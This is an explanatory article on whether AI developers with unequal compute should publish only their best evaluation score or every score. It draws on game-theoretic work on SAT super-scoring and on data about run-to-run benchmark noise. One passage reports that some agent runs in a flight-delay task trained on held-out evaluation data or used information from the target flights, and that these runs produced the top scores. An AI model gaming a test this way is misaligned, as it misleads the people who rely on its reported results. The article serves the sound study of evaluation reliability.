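# Reporting the best evaluation attempt or every attempt: what each rule predicts for AI developers with unequal compute

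## What is the difference between reporting the best attempt and reporting them all?

Companies that build AI models measure them with evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, that yield a score. Regulators, customers and people who maintain public rankings rely on these scores, but often the developer runs the evaluation itself and decides what to publish. A model's score usually varies between runs, so a developer with the money to repeat an evaluation ends up with several scores for one model. One reporting rule has the developer publish only the best score, while another has it publish all of them. The choice of rule matters most when developers have unequal budgets. The closest theoretical work on this choice is about university admission tests, which some applicants can afford to take several times and others only once.

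Suppose two developers have equally good models. Each model would average 60% on a coding benchmark over a very large number of runs, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The first developer can pay for one run and the second for twenty. If each publishes only its best score, the first will publish a score near 60%, as likely below as above, and the second will publish one near 63%. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the second developer will publish the higher score 20 times in 21 (ignoring ties), even though its model is no better.

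If both developers must publish every score, the second developer's 63 appears in a list of twenty scores that centre on 60, and readers can see that it was a lucky run. The second developer still has the advantage of a more precise estimate, since twenty scores fix its average to within about a third of a point, while the first developer's single score leaves an uncertainty of a point and a half.

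The noise in this example is realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents (models equipped with tools) ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The best of ten identical runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. The gaps persisted at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory removes the randomness from a model's output.

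One pass over the same benchmark costs between $715 and $935 for three frontier models, according to public leaderboard figures in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and a pass over a related benchmark with images costs up to $2,270. Twenty passes would cost between $14,300 and $18,700 on the first and up to $45,400 on the second. A large laboratory could easily afford this. But *Messier* (2026), a public collection of agent evaluation results, reports spending about $10,000 on all the evaluations it contributed, and warns that rising costs widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes the newest agent benchmarks as becoming prohibitively expensive.

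### Attempts, reruns and variants

An *attempt* is one complete run of an evaluation that yields a score. A *rerun* is a further attempt with the same model and settings, so only chance can make the scores differ. A *variant* is a different version of a model that the developer puts through the same evaluation, such as another checkpoint (a saved state from training) or the result of another round of training. The best of twenty reruns beats the others only by luck, but the best of twenty variants may score highest partly because it is a better model, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with publishing only that score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta and a few other companies could do this on the ranking site Chatbot Arena.

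*Max-score reporting* means the developer publishes only its best score. *All-score reporting* means it must publish the score of every attempt, in order. The rule must specify the order because a reader may want to treat a fail followed by a pass differently from a pass followed by a fail.

Actual reports often fall between the two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a sample passage in which a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. For full credit, the developer must also state the number of runs behind the statistics. Readers learn much more from this than from max-score reporting, but they don't see the individual scores. The best run in the sample passage also used a slightly different prompt, so by the definitions above it was a separate attempt but not a rerun, and chance may not fully explain its high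 score.

### Three ways of showing one's best

People use "best score" for at least three different rules. Suppose an applicant takes a two-part test twice, scoring 700 in mathematics and 600 in reading the first time, then 620 and 690 the second time.

| Rule | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best complete attempt | The second sitting | 1310 |
| Best result on each part | Mathematics from the first sitting, reading from the second | 1390 |
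| Free choice of what to show | Whichever sittings the applicant sends | 1300, 1310 or both |
| All scores (for comparison) | Both sittings | 1300 and 1310 |

Only the second row is *super-scoring* in the strict sense, and no single sitting produced its total of 1390. The College Board, which owns the SAT admission test, distinguished the rules in *SAT Score-Use Practices by Participating Institution* (2009). Harvard considered the highest section scores across dates, Auburn University considered the single best date, and Georgetown University required all scores. *Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021), the paper this question comes from, uses "super-scoring" more loosely for any policy that lets an applicant report the maximum, and its mathematics concerns the best complete attempt.

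The distinction matters for AI because the two numbers can be far apart. Applied to single tasks, super-scoring counts a task as solved if any of k attempts solved it, a measure researchers call pass@k. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average and 37.0% in the best of its ten complete runs. Its pass@5, the share of tasks it would solve at least once in five tries, was 52.9%. A developer could call either 37.0% or 52.9% its best result, and the two differ by almost sixteen points.

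Free choice usually has the same result as max-score reporting, because an applicant who wants to look good and expects the college to care about the top score will send that score. The result is also the same when a college receives every score but commits to counting only the highest, and Kannan and colleagues treat that policy as equivalent. Free choice differs from max-score reporting only when the sender has another goal, such as showing consistency through several good results or looking worse than it is.

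### Signals, equilibrium and two kinds of error

Economists would call this a signalling problem, because a developer knows how good its model is and the reader has to rely on a noisy signal that may take resources to produce. A developer is *strong* if its model has the quality that matters for the decision and *weak* if it does not. The *reader* is whoever makes that decision based on the scores, whether a regulator, a customer, a leaderboard operator or the public. A strong developer cannot simply say that it is strong, because a weak one would say the same. An evaluation helps because strong developers' models pass it more often than weak developers' models, but how much it helps depends on how the score was obtained. A weak developer's model that passes one time in five has a 99% chance of passing at least once in twenty tries, and under max-score reporting the reader cannot distinguish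 that pass from one on a first and only attempt.

Readers can anticipate this, and developers can anticipate the readers, so the analysis is a search for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own while the others keep theirs. Suppose the reader accepts every developer that reports a pass. A developer that has failed and has the compute for a rerun then has reason to try again. As more weak developers get a pass this way, the reader would at some point do better to reject everyone. If the reader loses as much by accepting a weak developer as it gains by accepting a strong one, "accept every pass" and "rerun until you pass" can form an equilibrium only when at least half of reported passes still come from strong developers.

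Two rates measure how well a rule works. The *false negative rate* is the share of strong developers that the reader rejects, and the *false positive rate* is the share of weak developers that the reader accepts. If 100 strong and 300 weak developers each make one attempt, and the evaluation classifies 80% of each group correctly, the reader rejects 20 strong developers and accepts 60 weak ones, so both rates are 20%. Of the 140 developers accepted, 60 are weak, or 43%, and this share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate.

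The two rates can also be used to test whether a reporting rule is fair. A rule favours developers with larger budgets if strong developers with small budgets face a higher false negative rate than strong developers with large ones. Kannan and colleagues find that, in their model, reporting all scores is fairer by this measure and more accurate than reporting only the best.

### How the question arose in university admissions

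Until 2008, a US college that received one of an applicant's SAT scores received all of them. That June, the College Board announced that applicants could choose which scores to send, starting in March 2009. *Policy Shift Lets Students Withhold Low SAT Scores* (Cech, 2008) reported that they could choose only among whole test dates, and colleges could still demand the full record. Takers of the rival ACT had long been able to choose which scores to send, although Kannan and colleagues describe the older custom as covering both tests, and critics thought the College Board was catching up with a competitor. The College Board had tried the idea before, and an admissions consultant told The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Students to select SAT scores* (2008) that it had dropped the earlier version because students were taking too many tests.

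The new policy immediately drew the objection that it favored applicants with more money. Barmak Nassirian, of the national association of college registrars and admissions officers, told Cech that retaking the test had been a gamble because colleges would see a drop as well as a rise. The new policy removed much of that risk, and those who could pay for more sittings stood to gain most. The College Board waived the fee for poorer students' first two sittings, and each further one cost $45. The journalist Dana Goldstein pointed out that applicants could already cancel a sitting that went badly, but they had to do so before it was graded. The new policy gave them a much greater advantage by letting them choose after the scores were in.

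ACT, which had once discouraged super-scoring, was the next to change its policy. In October 2019, ACT (2019) announced that from September 2020 it would report super-scores in the strict sense and let students retake single sections. The pandemic delayed both changes. Super-scores were available by April 2021, but ACT decided not to introduce section retakes in the 2021–22 school year. Kannan and colleagues date both changes to 2020, but that was only the planned date.

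Fewer colleges now require applicants to submit every test score. The paper's example of one that did was Georgetown, whose dean of admissions argued in 2019 that four middling scores and one high one are more informative than the high one alone. Georgetown now asks for one full SAT or ACT, according to its *High School Credits and Standardized Testing*. Carnegie Prep (2026), a test-preparation firm, reported the change in June 2026.

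Access to retakes is unequal, and students from richer and more educated families retake the ACT more often. The rates quoted in the original paper come from *Does Superscoring Increase Subgroup Differences?*, in which Mattern and Radunzel (2019) analysed 1.9 million ACT takers in the graduating class of 2018. Overall, 44% took the test more than once, and 9% took it four times or more. The retake rate was 36% among students whose parents did not attend college and 62% among those with a parent who had gone beyond a bachelor's degree. It was 40% for family incomes below $36,000 a year and 60% for those above $80,000.

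These gaps had less effect than one might expect. On the ACT's 36-point scale, the difference between the two parental-education groups was 7.0 points when Mattern and Radunzel used each student's most recent score and 7.3 when they used super-scores. The comparison makes super-scoring look somewhat better than it should, because a most recent score already includes whatever the student gained by retaking the test. More awkwardly for the critics, students who had retaken the test several times earned better first-year grades than even their super-scores predicted. Mattern and Radunzel suggest that students who give up several Saturdays for a test probably also go to office hours.

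If they are right, the number of attempts is itself evidence about the applicant. Kannan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both groups contain the same share of strong students and differ only in how often they can take the test.

### From students to developers

In the AI case, the developer replaces the student, the reader replaces the college, and the compute budget (what a developer can spend on running its models) replaces the family's resources. A *well-resourced developer* can afford several attempts, and its counterpart can afford one. We also keep the assumption of equal talent, though it may be less realistic here, since a company that can pay for twenty evaluation runs can probably also pay for more training.

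The College Board and ACT administer their own tests and record every sitting, so a college that demands all scores can get them. These organizations have no obvious counterpart in AI evaluation, where a developer that runs a benchmark on its own machines may be the only party that knows how many times it did so.

The mapping may fail in five places: every rerun costs money, attempts can vary in size, the model can change between attempts, a developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, and a developer can hide attempts.

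## How much does choosing the best of several noisy runs raise a score?

Suppose a developer runs an evaluation twice on the same model and publishes the higher score. That score equals the midpoint of the two scores plus half the difference between them. Over many repetitions, the midpoint averages out to the model's true average, meaning its average score over a very large number of runs. The difference is never negative, so the published score is on average higher than the true average, unless the two runs always give the same score.

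The size of the excess depends on how much the runs vary. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, two independent runs differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ, and the better one exceeds the mean by half of that, about 0.56σ. For N independent runs, if a single run scores below x with probability F(x), all of them score below x with probability F(x)^N, which gives the distribution of the best score. The mean of that distribution rarely has a simple formula, but it is easy to compute numerically.

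| Equally good runs | Expected excess of the best over the true average | In points, if σ = 1.5 | Chance that one more run sets a new best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.8 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.7 | 17% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.3 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 2.8 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 3.4 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.8 | 1% |

Each additional run raises the expected best score by less because it is less likely to beat every earlier run and, when it does, it wins by a smaller margin on average. The second run has a one in two chance of beating the first, with an average winning margin of 1.13σ, so it adds 0.56σ to the expected best score. The eleventh has a one in 11 chance of beating the first ten, with an average winning margin of about 0.52σ, so it adds less than 0.05σ. Going from 10 runs to 100 adds about 1σ, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.7σ.

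Five runs give 62% of the gain that twenty give, so a developer can get most of the advantage without an enormous budget. At the $715 to $935 per pass mentioned earlier for SWE-bench Verified, the other fifteen passes would cost between $10,700 and $14,000 and add about 1.1 points. The larger gap in scores is between developers that can afford one run and those that can afford about five.

### How noisy agent evaluations are

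The value of 1.5 points for σ is the median standard deviation across twelve configurations tested by Bjarnason and colleagues. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and ran each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each configuration on 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an agent working on a task. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

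The normal formula fits these results fairly well. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so its best of ten runs should have been about 36.7%. It was 37.0%. For Devstral-2 on the other scaffold the formula gives 65.2%, and the actual best was 65.0%. The fit was worse for DeepSWE-preview on that second scaffold, where the formula gives 32.9% and the best run reached 32.4%. This was also the only one of the twelve configurations to fail a test for normality. Its runs reached 2.6 points below their average but only 1.0 above it. (With ten runs per configuration, the test would miss mild departures in the others.)

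Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs much. For one configuration the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how a server groups requests. Occasionally they change which word a model produces next, and the agent then builds on that word. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) about a bug in the web framework Django, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

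With noise of this size, detecting a small difference takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each of two agents needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level. The number is roughly 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)². With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point difference about 36. Publishing the best of five runs raises a developer's score by 1.7 points on average, and detecting a true difference of that size takes about 12 runs per agent.

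Some newer models vary less between runs than older ones, but the same model can be steady on one benchmark and erratic on another. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, reports standard deviations from 0.19 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its steadiest condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in its noisiest. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents repeatedly extend web applications, the grade of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 across three runs, against about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents speed up scientific programs, reports standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Tencent's Hy4-Preview. Some of this variation was timing noise, since scoring the same finished programs again moved a result by about 1.5 points. Publishing the best of five runs would add about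 2.9 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, more than the 2.0 points by which it trailed the agent ranked just above it. All these estimates are rough because they rest on only three runs per model.

Max-score reporting therefore favours erratic models as well as developers with more compute. If two models have the same true average but standard deviations of 0.19 and 2.47 points, reporting the best of five runs adds, on average, 0.2 points to the first model's score and 2.9 to the second's, although most users would probably prefer the first.

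### Why some benchmarks are noisier than others

If an agent solves a task with probability q, the variance of that outcome is q(1 − q), which is zero when the agent always or never solves the task and largest when q is one half. If the tasks are independent, the variance of the overall score is the average of these values divided by the number of tasks, so scores vary most between runs on short benchmarks with many tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

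The share of borderline tasks varies a lot. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with no tools and a single answer per run. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. For the median model, only about a quarter of the variance in outcomes came from differences between runs, and the rest came from differences in problem difficulty. If such a model passed half the problems, the formula above would give its score a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2.5 points on 99 problems, and about 1.1 on 500 problems of the same kind.

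Results vary more between runs when agents work over many steps. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested one coding agent on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users, one relaxed and one impolite, and ran each of the 32 combinations five times. The agent passed the automatic checks in all five runs for 15 combinations, failed in all five for one, and had mixed results for the other 16. Scores on a single long task can vary even more, because they are not averaged over hundreds of tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, and ran every configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted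 for 54% of the variance in scores. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

Zhou and colleagues also point out a limit to what reruns can achieve. A benchmark is a sample of possible problems, and repeating it does not make the sample larger. On their benchmark, unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty about a typical model's performance on new problems by only 14%. This matters less for comparing reporting rules, because two developers that run the same benchmark face the same problems and reruns exploit only the noise between runs. (The choice of problems does flatter the top of a ranking of different models, by an estimated 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified according to Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*)

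Hardware can also change scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Runs on different setups do not count as reruns here because their settings differ. Repeating the runs would not average out the gap, and readers could not explain it from a complete list of scores unless the developer also described the hardware.

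### What happens at the top of the distribution

The formula for the maximum depends on the highest few runs, and ten repetitions are too few to estimate those well. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The researchers scored each program by its AUC on a million flights that the agents never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The median standard deviation of AUC within a pairing was 0.0107.

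Keeping the best of three programs raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single attempt, the best of five by 0.0114 and the best of ten by 0.0136. These gains equal 0.76, 1.07 and 1.27 standard deviations. If the noise were normally distributed, the gains would be 0.82, 1.13 and 1.50 standard deviations, so the actual gains flattened somewhat sooner.

Those figures leave out runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs (3%) either trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. When some runs break the rules, the best score can exceed the average by far more than it does in the table above, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one run has broken them.

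### Best result on each benchmark, or best complete attempt

Developers usually publish results on several benchmarks at once, so they can super-score in the strict sense. Suppose a developer evaluates a model on four benchmarks, each with a σ of 1.5 points, and makes five complete attempts. If it publishes the best result on each benchmark, each of the four figures is on average 1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7 points too high, and so is their average.

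If the developer must instead choose one complete attempt, it can only pick the one with the highest average across the four benchmarks. Good luck on one benchmark tends to cancel bad luck on another, so this average has a standard deviation of 1.5/√4 = 0.75 points. Choosing the best of five attempts adds 1.16 × 0.75 ≈ 0.9 points, about half as much as super-scoring adds. With m equally noisy benchmarks, super-scoring inflates the average √m times as much as choosing the best complete attempt does. This assumes that luck is independent across benchmarks. If all four results rose and fell together, the two rules would give the same number.

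Super-scoring adds more when the benchmark is divided into smaller parts. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports three runs each of nine configurations on 65 tasks. The average score was 34.8, and taking the best of the three results on each task raised it to 53.7. Even for the noisiest configuration, whose complete runs had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the best of three complete runs would score only about 5 points above the configuration's average if the noise were normally distributed.

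### pass@k and pass^k

When each task is either solved or unsolved, taking the best of k results per task gives pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share it solves in all k tries. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from their ten runs. For each task, they calculate the chance that k runs drawn at random from the ten include at least one success (for pass@k) or are all successes (for pass^k), then average over tasks. For example, if an agent solved a task in three of the ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no success. The task therefore counts as 1 − 21/252, or 92%, towards pass@5, and as zero towards pass^5.

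| Agent | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in five | Solved in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (R2E-Gym scaffold) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 (nano-agent scaffold) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If all tasks had been equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and fewer than 1% in all five. The real figures, 52.9% and 15.5%, are much closer together because it nearly always solves some tasks and never solves others. The remaining gap means that over a third of the tasks would be solved in some of the five tries but not all.

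Reporting 52.9% is legitimate if the developer labels it as pass@5. A developer that ran the benchmark a hundred times would estimate the same pass@5 more precisely, while the score of its best complete run would keep rising by luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for prompt tuning, between which candidate looked best during the search and how well the whole procedure would do on fresh tasks. pass@5 describes a procedure that others can repeat, which is to make five tries at each task.

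Whether that procedure is useful depends on the user. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes. The flight-delay experiment is similar, since a team that makes several attempts and keeps the best legitimate program ends up with a better one. A user who can't recognise the right answer gets only the one-try success rate. If the agent has to succeed every time, the relevant measure is pass^k.

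The label must also specify what is being counted. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass@3 was about 8 points above pass@1 for agents operating business software, but these figures average the best partial scores. Even the strongest agent fully completed fewer than 4% of the tasks.

Another drawback of pass@k is that developers with small budgets may be unable to report it. Estimating pass@5, for example, takes at least five tries at every task, which rules out a developer that can afford only one complete run. That developer can still report a one-try score, which is noisier than an average over twenty runs but has the same expected value for an equally good model.

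## What does the original model prove?

Kannan and colleagues treat admission as a game between one college and many applicants. Applicants know whether they are strong or weak, and the test is pass-fail. The test has accuracy α, which is above one half, meaning that a strong applicant passes with probability α and a weak applicant fails with probability α. A share p of applicants are strong. In the basic version, p is below one half, because otherwise the college would do well to accept everyone without a test.

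A share φ of applicants can take the test only once. The rest can take it up to k times, and they decide after each result whether to take it again. The college does not know which group an applicant belongs to unless it sees a second score. It gains 1 for admitting a strong applicant, loses 1 for admitting a weak one and gets 0 for a rejection. An applicant gets 1 for admission and 0 for rejection.

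If a fraction q of the applicants who submit a certain record are strong, the college earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 for each one it accepts. It should therefore accept these applicants when more than half are strong and reject them when fewer than half are.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, with p = 0.4, α = 0.8 and φ = 0.5. Then 400 are strong and 600 are weak, and half of each group can take the test only once. If everyone took it once, 320 strong and 120 weak applicants would pass. About 73% of those who pass are strong, so the college would accept everyone who passes. Among the 560 who fail, only 80 (14%) are strong, so it would reject everyone who fails. Its payoff would be 320 − 120 = 200, or 0.200 per applicant. In general, a single pass is good enough for acceptance when αp is greater than (1 − α)(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − α.

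### Max-score reporting

If the college accepts every reported pass, well-resourced applicants retake the test until they pass or run out of attempts. With two attempts, a strong applicant passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)², or 96% in the example, and a weak applicant passes with probability 1 − α², or 36%.

For the college to keep accepting passes, at least half of them must still come from strong applicants. With k attempts, this means

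p[φα + (1 − φ)(1 − (1 − α)^k)] ≥ (1 − p)[φ(1 − α) + (1 − φ)(1 − α^k)].

The left side is the share of all applicants who are strong and report a pass, and the right side is the share who are weak and report one. Solving for p gives the lowest share of strong applicants at which the test is still useful:

p̂ₖ = [φ(1 − α) + (1 − φ)(1 − α^k)] / [φ + (1 − φ)(2 − α^k − (1 − α)^k)].

Above this threshold (and below one half), "accept every pass" and "retake until you pass" form an equilibrium. Below it, the college rejects everyone.

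| Attempts open to well-resourced applicants | Weak well-resourced applicants who report a pass | Threshold p̂ₖ | College's payoff at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.326 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.398 | 0.003 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.400 | 0 |

With unlimited attempts, every well-resourced applicant eventually reports a pass, and in this example the college is no better off than if it had rejected everyone. If only 30% of applicants were strong, four attempts would be enough to raise the threshold to 0.305, above p. The college would then reject all applicants, including those who passed on their only attempt.

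With two attempts, a second equilibrium is possible when p is between 0.241 and 0.259, just above the threshold, but not when p = 0.4. In that range, the college can either accept everyone who passes or reject everyone. If it rejects everyone, applicants have no reason to care whether they retake the test. If weak applicants then happen to retake it more often than strong ones, they collect enough lucky passes that the college is right to reject everyone.

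### All-score reporting with two attempts

When applicants must report everything and can make at most two attempts, the college may receive any of six records: pass, fail, pass–pass, pass–fail, fail–pass and fail–fail. Kannan and colleagues prove that if p lies between 1 − α and one half, the college admits exactly those applicants whose first result is a pass in every equilibrium. They call this the first-score equilibrium and prove the result by ruling out each alternative.

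The college must accept a single pass. Suppose it rejected applicants who stopped after one pass. Rejecting pass–pass and pass–fail as well would make sense only if at most half of the applicants with each of the three records were strong. Then at most half of all applicants who passed the first test would be strong, but 73% of them are. If the college instead accepted at least one of the longer records, every well-resourced applicant who passed the first test would take it again, because stopping would mean certain rejection. Only applicants who could take the test just once would then submit a single pass, and since 73% of them are strong, the college would be wrong to reject them.

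Only 14% of applicants who fail their first attempt are strong, so the college cannot sensibly accept all three records that begin with a fail. Nor can it sensibly accept a single fail but reject fail–pass or fail–fail, because then nobody who had failed would risk a second attempt, and again only 14% of applicants with a single fail would be strong.

The remaining possibility is that the college rejects a single fail but accepts a longer record, most plausibly fail–pass. Every well-resourced applicant who failed would then try again. A strong applicant fails and then passes with probability (1 − α)α, and a weak one with the same probability, α(1 − α). So 40% of applicants with a fail–pass record are strong, the same share as among all applicants, and the college should reject them. Among applicants with a fail–fail record, only 4% are strong.

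A pass after a fail could help an applicant only if strong applicants retook the test more often than weak ones. But if the college rewarded such a pass, weak applicants would retake the test too, since they would lose nothing by trying again.

### Why the order matters

The college need not treat pass–fail and fail–pass alike, even though a pass and a fail are equally likely in either order, because the applicants who choose to continue after a first pass may differ from those who choose to continue after a first fail.

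Kannan and colleagues give an example with p = 0.4 in which half of the strong well-resourced applicants retake the test after a first pass, but only a quarter of the weak ones do. The strong share among those with a pass–fail record is then (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25), or 57%, so the college accepts them. It still rejects applicants with a fail–pass record. Applicants with a first pass get in whatever they do next, so they have no reason to change their behaviour. The college could also reject pass–fail records. Everyone with a first pass would then stop, and the same people would get in.

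The paper concludes that the second score is not informative in equilibrium. It would be more accurate to say that the score never changes the decision, since it is still informative about the applicant. In the example just given, where the test is 90% accurate, 99% of applicants with two passes are strong, compared with 57% of those with a pass and a fail.

The college loses something by deciding on the first score. In the running example, if it could make every well-resourced applicant take the test twice and accept only those who passed both times, it would earn 0.232 per well-resourced applicant instead of 0.200. It can't do this because it doesn't know who is well-resourced. A well-resourced applicant who passed the first time would stop there and look like someone who could take the test only once.

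### How the two rules compare

The error rates follow directly from the two outcomes. The last two columns use α = 0.8.

| Error and rule | Single-attempt applicants | Well-resourced applicants | Well-resourced, k = 2 | Well-resourced, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, max-score | 1 − α | (1 − α)^k | 4% | 0.03% |
| False negative rate, all-score (first-score outcome) | 1 − α | 1 − α | 20% | 20% |
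| False positive rate, max-score | 1 − α | 1 − α^k | 36% | 67% |
| False positive rate, all-score (first-score outcome) | 1 − α | 1 − α | 20% | 20% |

Under max-score reporting, well-resourced applicants do better whether they are strong or weak. In the first-score outcome, an applicant's chance depends only on whether they are strong or weak.

With two attempts, the rules differ only in how they treat well-resourced applicants who fail and then pass. These make up a share (1 − φ)α(1 − α) of all applicants, and a fraction p of them are strong. Max-score reporting lets them in, which costs the college (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for each one. All-score reporting is therefore better for the college by

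(1 − φ)α(1 − α)(1 − 2p)

per applicant. In the example, 80 of the 1,000 applicants fail and then pass, of whom 32 are strong and 48 weak. Admitting them lowers the college's payoff by 16, from 200 to 184. The difference disappears if the test is perfect, if nobody can retake it or if half of the applicants are strong.

With k attempts, the advantage of the first-score outcome is (1 − φ)[(α − α^k)(1 − p) − ((1 − α) − (1 − α)^k)p]. With five attempts, the advantage is 0.102, more than half of what the college earns in the first-score outcome.

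The same logic holds for other sizes of gain and loss. If the college lost 2 instead of 1 by admitting a weak applicant, its payoffs with two attempts would be 0.080 under all-score reporting and 0.016 under max-score reporting. This case is relevant to regulators, who may worry more about approving a bad system than about rejecting a good one.

#### Who gains from the change

Single-attempt applicants have the same error rates under both rules. A strong one has an 80% chance of admission under either max-score or all-score reporting. All-score reporting closes the gap by removing well-resourced applicants' advantage. This leaves strong well-resourced applicants worse off, since the college rejects 20% of them instead of 4%.

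Single-attempt applicants could still benefit from all-score reporting, for one, because max-score reporting may make a pass so unreliable that the college rejects everyone. This happens when 30% of applicants are strong and applicants can make four attempts. All-score reporting would restore single-attempt applicants' 80% chance of admission.

The paper's model does not limit the number of places at the college. Suppose the college has room for 440 of the 1,000 applicants. In the first-score outcome, exactly 440 applicants pass on their first attempt, and all get in. Under max-score reporting with two attempts, 520 report a pass. If the college draws lots among them, a strong applicant who makes only one attempt sees their chance of admission fall to 68%. Competition for the top of an AI leaderboard resembles this case more than the original model, because one developer's lucky score pushes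 another developer down.

#### Rejections become less informative

All-score reporting has the drawback that a rejection is weaker evidence that an applicant is weak. With two attempts, the college rejects 48 strong applicants under max-score reporting and 80 under all-score reporting, and the strong share of those it rejects rises from 10% to 14%. Kannan and colleagues prove that this drawback holds in general, in Theorem 4 for two attempts and Theorem 9 for more (Theorems 8 and 10 in the published version).

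The college accepts this because the reduction in false positives is larger. It admits 120 weak applicants instead of 168, and the strong share of the admitted class rises from 68% to 73%. A reader who mainly wants to avoid missing strong developers might prefer max-score reporting.

### Three or more attempts

The claim that all-score reporting has only one possible outcome applies only to two attempts and values of p between 1 − α and one half. With three attempts, the first-score outcome is still an equilibrium, but there are others.

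In the running example, the college can also accept applicants who fail once and then pass twice. If every well-resourced applicant who could still complete this record tries to, 73% of those who succeed are strong, the same share as after a single pass, because the fail cancels one of the two passes. The college then rejects 7.2% of strong well-resourced applicants, compared with 20% of strong single-attempt applicants. It accepts 23.2% of weak well-resourced applicants and 20% of weak single-attempt applicants. Both gaps are smaller than under max-score reporting with three attempts, where the college rejects 0.8% of strong well-resourced applicants and accepts 48.8% of weak ones.

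The general result is that no all-score equilibrium has larger gaps than max-score reporting, as long as p is in the range where both rules produce useful outcomes. If p is below one half or k is above three, the gaps are strictly smaller. (The 2021 version of the paper has an indexing error in its construction of these extra equilibria, which Kannan and colleagues corrected for publication.)

"Smaller" may not mean much smaller, however. In one equilibrium that the paper does not work out, well-resourced applicants have five attempts and the college accepts any record with more passes than fails. Applicants continue until their passes outnumber their fails or they run out of attempts. A strong applicant's passes first outnumber fails after one attempt with probability 0.8, after three with probability 0.128 and after five with probability 0.041. For a weak applicant, the probabilities are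 0.2, 0.032 and 0.010. Every accepted record has exactly one more pass than fails, so 73% of accepted applicants are strong. Stopping earlier with equal passes and fails would not help, because the college can take such an applicant to be strong with probability 40%.

| Outcome with five attempts | Strong well-resourced applicants rejected | Weak well-resourced applicants accepted | College's payoff |
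|---|---|---|---|
| Max-score | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.098 |
| All-score, first-score outcome | 20% | 20% | 0.200 |
| All-score, passes must outnumber fails | 3.1% | 24.2% | 0.221 |

The rates for single-attempt applicants are 20% in every row. In the last row, the gap between strong applicants with small and large budgets is 16.9 percentage points, not far below the 20.0 points under max-score reporting. The advantage of weak well-resourced applicants has largely disappeared. The college also does better than in the first-score outcome because it uses the extra information.

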